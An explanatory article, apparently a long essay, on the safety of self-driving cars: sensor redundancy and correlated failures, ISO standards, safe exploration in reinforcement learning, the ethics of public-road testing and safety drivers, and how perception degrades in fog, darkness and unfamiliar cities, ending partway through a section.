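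If a lidar replaces the radar, fog affects both sensors. Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 takes place in fog, where each sensor misses 5 per cent of dangerous objects. Fog then accounts for half of each sensor's misses, and each sensor's overall miss rate is still one in 10,000. If the sensors' misses in fog are independent, the chance that an encounter takes place in fog and both sensors miss the object is 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400,000. The pair is then only 40 times better than one sensor. If fog hides the same objects from both, the chance is 0.001 × 0.05, or one in 20,000, and the second sensor only halves the risk. Testing either sensor by itself would give the same one-in-10,000 result in all three cases.

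Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using a majority vote of three subsystems to decide whether a situation is dangerous, so that the answer is wrong only if at least two fail together. If each subsystem misses dangers at a rate of at most *p* and raises false alarms at a rate of at most *p*, the combined system makes either mistake at a rate of at most 6*cp*², where *c* is how many times likelier a joint failure is than it would be if the subsystems failed independently. With *c* equal to 1, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires each subsystem to fail no more than about once in 77,000 hours. They conclude that roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to test the subsystems, instead of a billion.

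In the milder fog example, *c* is 250, and each subsystem would have to go 1.2 million hours between failures. The saving in test driving therefore depends on *c* being small, which is hard to establish. Joint failures are the only direct evidence, and in a system that meets the target they are about as rare as accidents, so measuring them would require the long test driving that the method was supposed to avoid.

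The paper argues that a camera in fog tends to miss objects while a lidar tends to report false ones, so the two rarely make the same mistake. It adds that a sensor that works poorly in fog will report danger and make the car slow down. The braking figures show that slowing down helps a great deal. But this argument holds only if the lidar errs on the side of false alarms and the software notices that conditions are bad, and both must be checked by testing sensors in real fog.

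*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) finds that redundancy makes testing easier only if the correlation between errors is extremely low, and that neural networks processing data from the same sensor generally do not meet this condition. This suggests that two networks can share weaknesses even when their designers built them separately. The result does not apply directly to a camera and a radar, which differ physically.

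Design can reduce the overlap. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* criticises the usual practice of fusing camera, radar and lidar into one description of the scene, because mud on a lens can then corrupt the only description the car has. The alternative is to give the cameras one channel and the radar and lidar another, each able to drive the car on its own. This costs more and loses some of the accuracy gained by combining readings early.

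### What the ISO standards require

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) each cover some of these risks. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken chip, a loose connection or a programming bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and whether someone could still control the car. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the loss of both rear lights as an example of the lowest safety level, A, and camera or brake-light failures as examples of level B. The strictest level, D, corresponds to about 10 failures in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, the same rate that Reid and colleagues derived for localisation.

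A car can meet that standard and still hit the pedestrian, because the network can fail to recognise a person in a dark coat even when every chip works. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers these cases, in which a system works as built but its design or performance is inadequate. The developer has to identify the system's weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, improve the system or restrict where it operates, test known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and monitor the cars once they are in use. The standard also applies to remote assistance where bad advice could create a hazard. ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

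Some causes fall partly under each of the two standards. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which condenses and blurs the picture. The crack is a hardware fault, the condensation comes from the weather, and the picture blurs only because of both.

Failure rates are harder to apply to software than to hardware. Chips of the same type fail at random times, so engineers can measure an average rate. Software failures are systematic, according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), meaning that each results from a particular flaw that only a design change can remove. A fixed network that overlooks a certain kind of pedestrian will do so every time it receives the same input. The number of failures per hour depends on how often such pedestrians appear, and therefore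 on where the car drives as well as on its software. ISO 21448 suggests turning a risk target for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components, but according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the standard is vague about how to do so.

### What calculation cannot settle

A calculation can rule out a design without a test drive. For example, a car that needs a full second to react cannot stop in time for the pedestrian at 50 km/h under the braking assumed above. But a car that satisfies every formula may still be unsafe, because the formulas depend on the quantities that are hardest to know, such as how often people step out from behind vans, how hard other drivers brake, how far a network's performance drops in an unfamiliar city, and how often fog causes two sensors to fail at once.

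A calculation also cannot confirm that a finished car meets its limits. Reid and colleagues concede that reasonably sized test fleets might have to drive for decades to demonstrate the reliability their paper requires. Simulation does not solve this, because the simulator must be checked too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that perfectly predicts the accident rate of one version of the software. Once in 100 million times, a new version makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulator's virtual drivers have never encountered that manoeuvre, they may react to it calmly, and the new version will look as safe as the old one.

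## Why a cleaning robot can experiment and a car on the road cannot

A car could learn how people react to an unfamiliar manoeuvre by trying it in traffic. Reinforcement learning depends on this kind of exploration, but some experiments are dangerous. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping because it may find a better one, but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

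The paper used the robot to show that exploration needs limits even in an office. Olah (2016) repeated the mopping example when he announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and described such problems as minor at the time but important for future systems. Both the robot and a car can experiment within limits, but the robot can safely try more.

### What a mistake costs

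Suppose that a 4 kg cleaning robot moves at 0.3 metres a second. Its energy of motion is half its mass times its speed squared:

½ × 4 × 0.3² ≈ 0.2 joules

An apple has about as much after falling 18 centimetres. For a 2,000 kg car at 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres a second, the same formula gives:

½ × 2,000 × 13.4² ≈ 180,000 joules

That is about a million times as much, and equals the energy of the same car after a 9-metre fall, so even an ordinary bump from the car can kill. An ordinary bump from the robot hurts nobody, though the robot can still do serious harm with energy from elsewhere, which is why the example includes an electrical outlet.

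Most of the robot's failed experiments are also reversible. If a new mopping stroke leaves streaks, somebody wipes the floor again. Learning takes repeated trials because a single trial is weak evidence of whether an action is good on average. The robot can repeat a bad stroke fifty times to be sure that it is bad, but a car cannot test a swerve beside a cyclist this way because hitting the cyclist could not be undone.

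The office manager can run the robot at night behind a locked door, so that nobody is near it while it learns. A car on a public road shares the street with pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who have not agreed to take part in an experiment. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a robot should avoid situations where it could easily do damage, for example by not carrying a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. A car cannot take an equivalent precaution, because normal driving involves moving fast near people.

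A person watching the robot has time to step in. If the person takes 0.65 seconds to react, which is in the middle of the typical range for drivers, the robot moves 20 centimetres in that time, while the car moves almost 9 metres before it starts to brake.

Finally, the robot can usually just stop. Amodei and colleagues point out an exception, which is that a robot carrying a heavy box can do harm by suddenly ceasing to act. A car in fast traffic normally can't stop safely, because stopping in its lane endangers everyone behind it.

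All these differences depend on the circumstances. A car driving around an empty car park at 1 metre a second has 1,000 joules of kinetic energy, no one nearby and plenty of room to stop, so it can experiment with its steering much as the robot experiments with its mop. A machine that cleans factory floors with harsh chemicals would need much tighter limits than the office robot.

### Random actions at ten decisions a second

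Epsilon-greedy is one of the simplest exploration methods. The software usually takes the action it currently rates best, but in a small fraction of decisions, called epsilon, it picks an action at random.

Consider a car that makes ten decisions a second and takes a random action 1 per cent of the time. Assume that one random action in 10,000 causes a crash:

- 10 decisions × 3,600 seconds = 36,000 decisions an hour
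- 1 per cent of 36,000 = 360 random actions an hour
- 10,000 ÷ 360 ≈ 28 hours of driving per crash

If a fleet of 3,000 cars, the size of Waymo's, drove this way at the same time, one would crash about every 33 seconds. For exploration to cause no more than one crash in a million hours, each car could take only one random action every 100 hours, so it would learn very slowly.

The one-in-10,000 figure is made up, and the true figure would vary enormously from one moment to the next. Almost any steering command is harmless on an empty desert road, but many would be disastrous next to a cyclist. A random action that lasts a tenth of a second may also have little effect. If the car accelerates sideways at 3 m/s² for that long, it shifts 1.5 centimetres before the next decision can begin to correct it.

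But such a brief twitch teaches the software very little. To learn whether swerving around a pedestrian works, the car has to swerve long enough to get around her. Holding the same sideways acceleration for a full second moves the car 1.5 metres, twice the spare room on each side of the widest passenger car in an American freeway lane. Similarly, Amodei and colleagues argue that exploration methods that follow one plan over a longer period can do more harm than random actions, because a bad plan carried out consistently goes further wrong than a few scattered errors.

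Another method, R-max, treats every action the software has not yet tried as promising. In a maze or a video game this makes the search efficient, because the software quickly visits all the places it doesn't know. On a road, the untried actions include driving along the pavement and entering a level crossing after the barriers start to fall, and R-max would favour them because the software has no experience of them.

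Human learners avoid most of this with a little prior knowledge. Amodei and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about them. Safe exploration research is largely an attempt to give software similar prior knowledge.

### Why a list of forbidden actions is not enough

The obvious remedy is to let the software explore but forbid dangerous actions. According to Amodei and colleagues, this is often enough in real projects. In their example, whenever a robot helicopter gets too close to the ground, a fixed routine overrides the learned policy and spins up the propellers to gain height. The routine works because a helicopter in an open field has few ways to fail, and its designers know them in advance.

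The list of rules gets longer as the surroundings vary more. A ban on wet mops near wall outlets does not cover an extension lead on the floor or a laptop under a desk. On the road, rules also conflict. "Never cross the centre line" is sensible until a fallen tree blocks the lane, and a car cannot safely obey "never stop on a railway crossing" when a pedestrian is in front of it and a train is approaching. Engineers can write exceptions for individual conflicts, but twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, a cyclist alongside or a missing lane line, produce more than a million combinations, which is too many for any engineer to go through.

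A prohibition also works only if the car detects that it applies. A rule against accelerating towards a person does nothing when the perception system has classified the person as a shadow. Amodei and colleagues warn that safety checks which rely on trained networks may fail silently when the real world differs enough from the training data. The same unfamiliar scene can therefore cause the policy to choose a bad action and keep the check from detecting it.

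Fixed rules are still useful against dangers that engineers can anticipate. Automatic emergency braking, for example, prevents some crashes whatever the rest of the software does. But such rules would protect a car that explored freely only from the dangers someone had anticipated, and exploring can lead the car into others.

### Six ways to explore more safely

Amodei and colleagues describe six general approaches from earlier research to experimenting safely without listing every danger. They discuss these approaches for robots and learning systems in general, and driving makes each one difficult in a different way.

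**Risk-sensitive objectives** change what the software maximises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious merge always earns 10 points, while a bold merge earns 12 but has a one-in-100,000 chance of a crash that loses 100,000 points. The bold merge earns 11 points on average, so software that maximises the average chooses it. A rule that allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a crash forbids it. Other versions penalise variation in the results or optimise for the worst case. Optimising for the worst case works poorly on a two-lane road, because any oncoming car could swerve across the line and the software could eliminate that risk only by not driving.

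A risk limit works only if the software's estimate of the risk is accurate. Telling a one-in-100,000 chance of a crash from a one-in-a-million chance by experience takes hundreds of thousands of aggressive merges, some of which end in crashes. The limit makes the software avoid risks it has estimated correctly, but those estimates have to come from something other than experiments on the road.

Demonstrations can supply some of that knowledge. The software starts from recordings of expert behaviour and explores only small departures from it. Driving suits this method unusually well, since people drive every day on every kind of road and a car with sensors can record them. But careful drivers rarely get into the situations where the software most needs examples, such as skids, so the recordings contain very few of them.

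Simulation removes the danger of experimenting, because simulated crashes hurt no one. The software can learn in the simulator which actions are dangerous, then explore more cautiously in the real world. Amodei and colleagues expect that some real exploration will probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures every complex situation perfectly. For cars, the hardest thing to simulate is how other people react, so the software can learn in simulation that a swerve is safe when it is not.

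**Bounded exploration** lets the software try any action inside a region where even the worst one is recoverable. The paper's example is a quadcopter high above the ground, where a person or another program has ample time to rescue it. A test track gives a car similar room for error, and researchers have let a real car learn by trial and error on a quiet stretch of road with a safety driver on board. In normal traffic, the safe region is small and keeps moving. A car in the middle of an empty lane could safely experiment with shifting its position by 10 centimetres or braking slightly earlier for a red light. Such experiments may make the ride smoother, but they teach the car nothing about emergencies, because emergencies fall outside the safe region.

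**A trusted fallback policy** allows bolder experiments. The software may try an action if a simpler policy that engineers already trust could still recover from it. In the paper's words, "It's fine to dive towards the ground" as long as the aircraft can pull out in time. For a car, the trusted policy might be to brake in a straight line. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 277 milliseconds and braking of 7 m/s², the car needs 17.7 metres to stop, so the software could experiment as long as it kept more than that distance clear ahead. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only half that deceleration, the car needs 31.5 metres. If the software overestimates grip, it can permit experiments from which the fallback cannot recover. The fallback can also fail if a pedestrian steps into the clear space ahead.

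**Human oversight** means asking a person before trying anything risky. Amodei and colleagues write that the software may explore too often for a person to check, or act too fast for a person to judge. Both problems arise in driving. At 360 random actions an hour, the supervisor would have to approve one every ten seconds. In an emergency, connection delay and reaction time would make a remote supervisor's answer too late. The software would therefore have to decide which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it would need something safe to do while it waited.

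Asking a person for help works better when the car knows well in advance that a difficult manoeuvre is coming. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) combines traffic data with simulation to estimate how many operators a county would need if people supervised self-driving cars as they merged on its interstate highways. It shows that fewer operators are needed when connected cars cooperate with each other and when the work is pooled across a larger region. A map shows every merge, so a car can call for a supervisor before it gets there, but it cannot do the same for a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

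Engineers can combine the six routes, which works much better than using any one alone. A policy might learn first from recorded human driving, make its mistakes in simulation, practise on a closed track and only then go onto public roads, with a fallback system and a safety driver. By then it is no longer taking random actions, but it will still meet situations that were missing from every earlier stage, and the company will learn from what happens.

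### Public roads as a laboratory

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, argue that this last stage is also exploration, and that it puts people outside the company at risk. They compare the categories in the 2016 paper with real accidents. Tesla collected data from cars it had sold to customers, while Uber hired test drivers to log thousands of miles. They say both companies risked the lives of pedestrians and other drivers to gather data for their navigation systems. People should have expected the products to fail, because they were effectively in public beta-testing, where a developer gives users unfinished software to find its faults.

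Testing a self-driving car in traffic fits the definition of exploration quite well if the company is the learner. The car itself normally takes the action its software rates best, so it isn't exploring in the technical sense. But the company could keep the car on a test track, where it knows the risks, and it sends the car into traffic partly to discover what will go wrong. The risk per hour is far lower than with random steering, but the people who bear it still have no say.

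Raji and Dobbe also conclude that two fatal crashes happened mainly because people did not use the safety features properly, a cause that a technical account of safe exploration easily leaves out. Federal investigators of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, found that managers could review how their test drivers behaved but rarely did. In the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, the driver could have overridden the system at any time but relied on it too much.

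Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, propose rules borrowed from medical research. People should be told that they are subjects of an experiment, what its purpose and risks are, and have a real chance to opt out. Testers should not remove working protections, as Uber did when it disabled the factory emergency braking on its test Volvos. Companies should report harm publicly and set thresholds at which testing stops.

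Informed consent is the hardest of the three proposals to apply to a street, because a pedestrian can opt out only by staying at home. *Experiments and Consent* (2019), a blog post that answers critics of Uber's testing, points out that most fields outside medicine and academia do not customarily ask for consent before experimenting. Online companies, for example, routinely run experiments on their users. That is true, but the comparison is weak when a failed experiment can kill a passer-by. The other two proposals are working emergency brakes and public crash reports, which a city can require without each resident's consent.

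### Learner drivers as a precedent

People who defend road testing often point out that society already lets beginners practise in traffic. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* acknowledges that testing puts the public at risk, and argues that what matters is how much risk and whether we should tolerate it. It compares the test cars to teenagers, who go out on the road with an adult beside them long before they drive well.

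Teenagers are surprisingly safe drivers when supervised. NIH's *Teen crash risk highest during first three months after getting driver’s license* (2018) describes a study of 90 teenagers and 131 parents in Virginia, with cameras and software in their cars. While the teenagers had learner's permits, their rate of crashes and near misses was similar to that of adults. In the first three months after they got their licences, that rate was eight times as high as in the previous three months.

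*Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016) attributes much of the difference to "co-driving". The parent tells the learner to slow down before a turn, or warns that somebody might step out from a hidden crossing. Because the parent is making many of the decisions, the learner makes fewer mistakes. This keeps everyone safe, but it hides what the learner cannot yet do, and mistakes are an essential part of learning. A safety driver in a test car usually cannot give the software a hint ten seconds ahead, and instead has to notice that it is making an error and take over.

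The comparison does support releasing self-driving cars gradually. North America and Australia use graduated licensing, which at first keeps new drivers out of more dangerous conditions. Simons-Morton and Ehsani report that such schemes reduce crashes, although researchers do not know which part of them causes the reduction. Self-driving companies similarly start in a few easy districts and add harder ones later. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes a "Driver Licensing Test" for self-driving cars, as part of an assessment that included trials at the University of Michigan's test track.

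The comparison with learner drivers is much weaker as an argument that testing on the road is acceptable. A sixteen-year-old has spent years as a pedestrian and a passenger, wants to stay alive, and already knows that hitting someone is bad. Society also has no other way to produce experienced drivers, whereas a company can test its software in a simulator first. A teenager's bad habit affects only one car, but a bad software update gives every car in the fleet the same habit at once.

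Sharing also lets a whole fleet learn from one car's mistake. Teenagers each have to learn for themselves, and not all do so quickly. In the Virginia study, their rate of crashes and near misses did not fall during the first year of independent driving. *HazAPP*, the plan for a trial of better parental instruction, cites research in which teenagers' crashes fell by 40 per cent after 18 months. The two findings may not conflict, because they cover different periods and count different events.

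### How much a safety driver reduces the risk

A company can also reply that a trained person sits behind the wheel, able to take over. Waymo relied heavily on such operators in its early years. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads since 2009, most of them with an operator in the car.

A safety driver reduces the risk only if he catches the errors, and catching them gets harder as they become rarer. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe this as counter-intuitive: as the software matures, it becomes more difficult for the supervisor to keep testing safe. Some invented figures show how it could happen:

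| Software makes a dangerous error every | Supervisor misses | Uncaught error every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 miles |
| 1,000 miles | 1 in 10 | 10,000 miles |
| 1,000 miles | 1 in 5 | 5,000 miles |

In the first row, the software is so poor that the supervisor stays alert. In the second, the software is a hundred times better, but the supervisor is bored and the street is no safer. In the third, his attention slips a little further, and the car with the better software is twice as dangerous to other people as the car in the first row. So relaxing supervision because the software has improved would be a mistake until the car is nearly safe enough to drive by itself.

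Supervision can limit the risk of testing, but having a person in the seat does not prove that it has. A company needs evidence that its safety drivers stay alert and react in time to the kind of error its current software makes. Crash-free miles from an earlier phase do not show this, because the errors then were more frequent and probably easier to spot.

### The cost of waiting

The most serious argument for accepting some risk is that delay also kills people. Kalra and Groves (2017) of RAND, an American research institute, make this argument in *The Enemy of Good*. *The Enemy of Good* compares allowing self-driving cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect.

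RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples from the model. If cars that are 10 per cent safer go on sale in 2020 and become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, they save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040, people adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the short term in most of the 500 scenarios the researchers examined, and in the long term in all of them.

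Much of this follows from the assumptions that the cars are already safer than people on the day they go on sale and that they improve faster because they drive more. On those assumptions, waiting means giving up twenty years of benefit. Early release also looks better in the model because self-driving cars account for few miles at first. If the cars were 10 per cent *more* dangerous than people but did only 1 per cent of American driving, they would cause about 37 extra deaths a year, based on the 37,000 road deaths that RAND gives for 2016. That looks like a small loss compared with the hundreds of thousands of lives saved in later decades.

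But the 37 people would die so that others could be safer later, and nobody would have asked them. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, which documents the model, Kalra and Groves raise the question of how to trade smaller short-term risks for larger long-term gains, which the model cannot answer. In medical research, Millar and Heppner explain, subjects must with few exceptions receive the best existing care, regardless of how much the experimental treatment might help future patients. A car that is safer than a human driver from the start largely avoids this conflict, and that is the case Kalra and Groves defend.

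The argument also does not support exploration by the car itself. A car that crashes every 28 hours because it takes random actions is not 10 per cent safer than a human driver. The model requires cars to improve with experience, and they can do that while always taking the action they rate best, because other road users produce plenty of unfamiliar situations.

Kalra said that the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. A public backlash after one crash could stop the industry, and might lead to more deaths than a slower start would. RAND disclosed that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

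The dispute has continued through comparisons to medical trials. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a December 2025 post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a treatment that works so well that doctors end the trial early and give it to everyone. It also quotes an author of a forthcoming book who thinks a drug trial with as many deaths and injuries would have been halted. The second comparison lacks a control group. Patients die in many cancer trials, and researchers judge the drug by whether more of them die with it than without it. The neurosurgeon's comparison needs a control group too, but a fair one is hard to find for cars that drive only in selected cities and weather.

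RAND acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted method for telling whether a car was safer than a human driver. *Driving to safety*, a 2016 paper, calculated that showing that a car is safer from records of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. If a regulator requires proof before release that a car is 10 per cent safer than a human driver, the company can therefore collect that evidence only by putting a great many cars on the road.

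## Sensor and perception tests in bad weather, darkness and unfamiliar places

A company can learn a lot about its perception software before the car drives anywhere. Researchers record sensor data on real streets, people mark every car and pedestrian in the recordings by hand, and the software then has to find them. Nobody gets hurt when it misses one, and every new version can be tested on the same recordings, including those made in fog.

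Most of these tests report average precision. The software draws a box around each object it detects and gives the box a confidence level. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the hand-drawn one enough, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more real objects but also adds more false ones. Average precision is the share of boxes that are correct, averaged as the software finds more of the real objects, on a scale from 0 to 100. The rules differ between datasets, so scores are comparable only within one test.

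### Lidar and radar in fog and rain

Fog droplets are about 1 to 40 micrometres across, and lidar light has a wavelength of roughly one micrometre, so the droplets scatter it strongly. Some of the light bounces straight back, which engineers call backscatter, and produces false echoes close to the car. The rest weakens on the way to the object and again on the way back.

How much survives depends on the visibility. *FogDrive* (2026), a driving dataset with simulated fog, defines this as the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5 per cent of its value in clear air. Fog removes the same fraction of the light in every metre. If laser light fades about as fast as visible light, the share that survives a path of length *d* at visibility *V* is 0.05^(*d*/*V*). For a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, the light has to travel 50 metres there and back:

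- light fog, visibility 165 metres: 0.05^(50/165) ≈ 40 per cent
- moderate fog, visibility 100 metres: 0.05^(50/100) ≈ 22 per cent
- dense fog, visibility 50 metres: 0.05^(50/50) = 5 per cent

In dense fog, only 0.25% of a lidar's light gets through the fog on the trip to a person 50 metres away and back. Light travelling from the person to a camera crosses the fog only once, so lidar has no natural advantage over a camera in daytime fog.

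Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, tested a lidar in fog from a stage fog machine. They parked one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres from the lidar in an outdoor car park and blew fog in between. Their lidar recorded the whole returning signal, whereas a typical commercial unit keeps only the two or three strongest echoes of each pulse. The thickest fog cut the echoes from the vehicles to less than 40 per cent of their normal strength, and the vehicle's echo was among the three strongest in only 34.9 per cent of the measurements aimed at it. In moderate fog, it was among the three strongest in 65.8 per cent of measurements but was the strongest in only 26.4 per cent. A lidar that kept one echo per pulse would therefore usually have recorded something other than the vehicle.

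This loss is less serious at such short range. A car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high fills nearly 8,000 of this lidar's measuring directions at 15 metres, and a third of them would still outline it. At 60 metres the same car fills only about 500, and the light has to cross four times as much fog if the fog is even. The test also used parked vehicles and no pedestrians. It measured lost echoes but not how many road users a detector would miss as a result.

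Fog barely affects radar, because radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, a hundred times the size of the largest droplets. *FogDrive* therefore leaves its radar data unchanged at every fog level. This modelling decision rests on physics and earlier measurements rather than a new test, but few engineers would dispute it.

Rain also weakens lidar. *RESOLVE* (2026), a dataset from roadside sensors, reports that raindrops scatter the laser light and shorten the range. Rain affected low-resolution lidars more, but even a high-resolution one sometimes missed a nearby target. A wet road also reflects much of the laser light onwards, like a mirror, instead of back to the car.

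### Cameras in rain, snow and darkness

Drops on the camera lens bend the light, snowflakes cover parts of the picture, and spray lowers the contrast. At night, most of the light comes from the headlights and spreads out with distance, so a pedestrian 50 metres ahead receives about a quarter as much as one at 25 metres. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. Oncoming headlights can saturate part of the camera chip, so every point there records the same maximum value and a person standing beside the lamp disappears from the image. On a wet road, the car's own light reflects forwards, which leaves the lane lines dark, and each oncoming lamp produces a bright streak below it.

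In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera-based object detectors on 12,424 pictures taken on clear days, then tested them, without further training, on 3,134 pictures of fog, rain, snow and night. Darkness had the largest effect, cutting the five detectors' average precision by 50 to 63 per cent. Rain cut it by 19 to 35 per cent, snow by 16 to 24 per cent, and fog by at most 3 per cent.

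These are the losses for the detector that did best in clear weather, together with the number of training examples it had of each object:

| | Car | Person | Truck | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 139,549 | 16,784 | 7,424 | 2,732 |
| Loss in fog | 1% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Loss in rain | 6% | 24% | 21% | 52% |
| Loss in snow | 0% | 10% | 38% | 58% |
| Loss at night | 22% | 35% | 91% | 78% |

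The finding that fog did no harm is doubtful, because the clear-weather test pictures come from a different dataset and contain about eleven cars each, compared with four in the fog pictures. Crowded scenes are harder because they have more small and half-hidden cars, so the emptier streets in the fog pictures may have offset the effect of the fog. The night results for trucks and buses are based on only 22 trucks and 57 buses.

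The result for pedestrians at night is much more reliable, because the test included 829 of them. The same detector found 55 per cent of pedestrians in clear daylight and 36 per cent in the dark. Many of those it missed were probably small and far away, and the detectors were trained without any night pictures. A company that operates at night trains on night recordings, so its detector's performance should drop much less in the dark. The test therefore shows how badly a detector can do in conditions missing from its training, not how well today's driverless taxis detect pedestrians at night. Lidar avoids most of this problem, and *RESOLVE* reports that lidar detections stayed steadier at night than camera detections.

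### A new city, or a new sensor

Unlike bad weather, a new city changes the objects that a detector has to recognise. The clearest study of this, *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), trained a lidar detector on recordings made on clear days around Karlsruhe and tested it on Waymo's recordings from Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View. On fully visible cars less than 30 metres away, it scored 11.9, compared with 85.3 for the same kind of detector trained on Waymo's data.

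The detector found most of the cars but scored only 11.9 because its boxes were the wrong size. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup more than 5 metres long, while in Germany it was the Volkswagen Golf, about a metre shorter. To count as a detection, a box had to overlap the vehicle by 70 per cent in three dimensions. Suppose a pickup is 5.3 metres long, 2 wide and 1.9 high, and the detector places a box of 4 by 1.8 by 1.5 metres entirely inside it. The overlap is the box's volume divided by the pickup's, 10.8 ÷ 20.1 cubic metres, or 54 per cent, so the pickup counts as missed.

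When Wang and colleagues gave the detected cars their correct sizes and changed nothing else, the score rose from 11.9 to 77.1. They also tried two corrections that a company could use. Resizing the cars in the German training data to match the American average brought the score to 53.3, and further training on ten labelled American scenes brought it to 70.9. A one-metre error at the far end of the pickup's bounding box makes little difference to a car braking behind it, but it matters when overtaking.

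Newer tests mostly use nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes an end-to-end model trained only on the Boston data. Its planned path differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.61 metres in Boston and by 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. The share of its paths that would have hit something rose from 0.01 per cent in Boston to between 0.10 and 0.51 per cent in Singapore. These figures come from comparing the paths with recorded traffic, and no car drove them. The worst district had about five times the collision rate of the best, which suggests that "a new city" is too broad a description of the conditions a car has to handle.

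The paper's remedy is to let the network keep adjusting to unlabelled data from the new place. This closed 10 to 36 per cent of the gap in path error and 8 to 46 per cent of the gap in collisions, so most of the loss remained. A network that keeps changing on the road also differs somewhat from the one its engineers tested.

Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CityGen*, went the other way, training on Singapore and testing on Boston:

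| Test in Boston | Trained on both cities | Trained on Singapore only | Singapore plus synthetic Boston pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection (average precision) | 16.5 | 10.2 | 13.1 |
| Map of the road around the car (overlap) | 76.0 | 43.5 | 50.8 |
| Planned paths that collide | 0.37% | 0.44% | 0.35% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the model trained on both cities had more than twice as much data. But when Qian and colleagues halved the real data used in their synthetic method, detection fell by only 0.6 points, so the amount of data probably explains little of the gap. The collision figures are less reliable, because the collision rate improved to 0.33 per cent with half the data, and differences of this size therefore look like noise.

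Moving the same software to different sensors causes similar trouble. *MAGneT-3D* (Kotb, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that a common type of detector learns where in the picture objects usually appear. If it is trained on a camera with a 70-degree view and then moved to one with a 90-degree view, it still places nearly all its boxes inside the original 70 degrees, so it can miss a pedestrian near the edge of the picture. The paper's redesigned detector scored 32.9 on the dataset it was trained on and averaged 18.6 on other datasets, where the older design averaged 12.1. Lidar detectors have the same weakness. *AutoExpert* (2025) describes a severe drop in performance when one was moved from one public dataset to another, and attributes it to differences in the lidars' range, density and sensitivity. A company that replaces its sensors, as Waymo has just done with the Ojai, therefore creates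 a distributional shift even on familiar streets.

### Objects that are rare in the training data

The losses in the table were generally larger for objects that were rarer in the training pictures, which contained 51 cars for every bus. In snow, the losses rose exactly in order of rarity, from none for cars, through people and trucks, to 58 per cent for buses. In rain, the order was nearly the same. Mahin and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the size and shape of the objects and to lighting. Size can't be the whole explanation, since a bus is bigger than a car. A detector trained on thousands of examples of an object has probably learned many ways of recognising it, so it can still recognise the object when snow makes some of them unusable. If it has seen only a few examples, it may depend on one or two.

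This reading is only plausible, because the two datasets come from different streets, with different buses. A proper test would be to remove most of the cars from the training pictures, train again, and check whether recognition of cars became as fragile as recognition of buses.

Things much rarer than a bus, such as a mattress on the motorway, a loose horse or somebody in a carnival costume, may not appear in the training data at all. A detector with only four categories can label the mattress a car or miss it, and neither its training nor its test score rewards it for doing better. Lidar helps because it measures a solid surface whether or not the software can identify it, but lidar alone cannot show whether the object is hard enough to matter.

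More driving also helps. If an object appears once in a million miles, a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day will pass one about every three days. Somebody still has to find those few seconds in the recordings, and the first car to meet the object has to handle it without training on such recordings.

### Noticing that conditions are unfamiliar

If a car cannot be ready for everything, it should at least recognise when it is out of its depth, so that it can slow down or stop. Engineers have several ways of attempting this:

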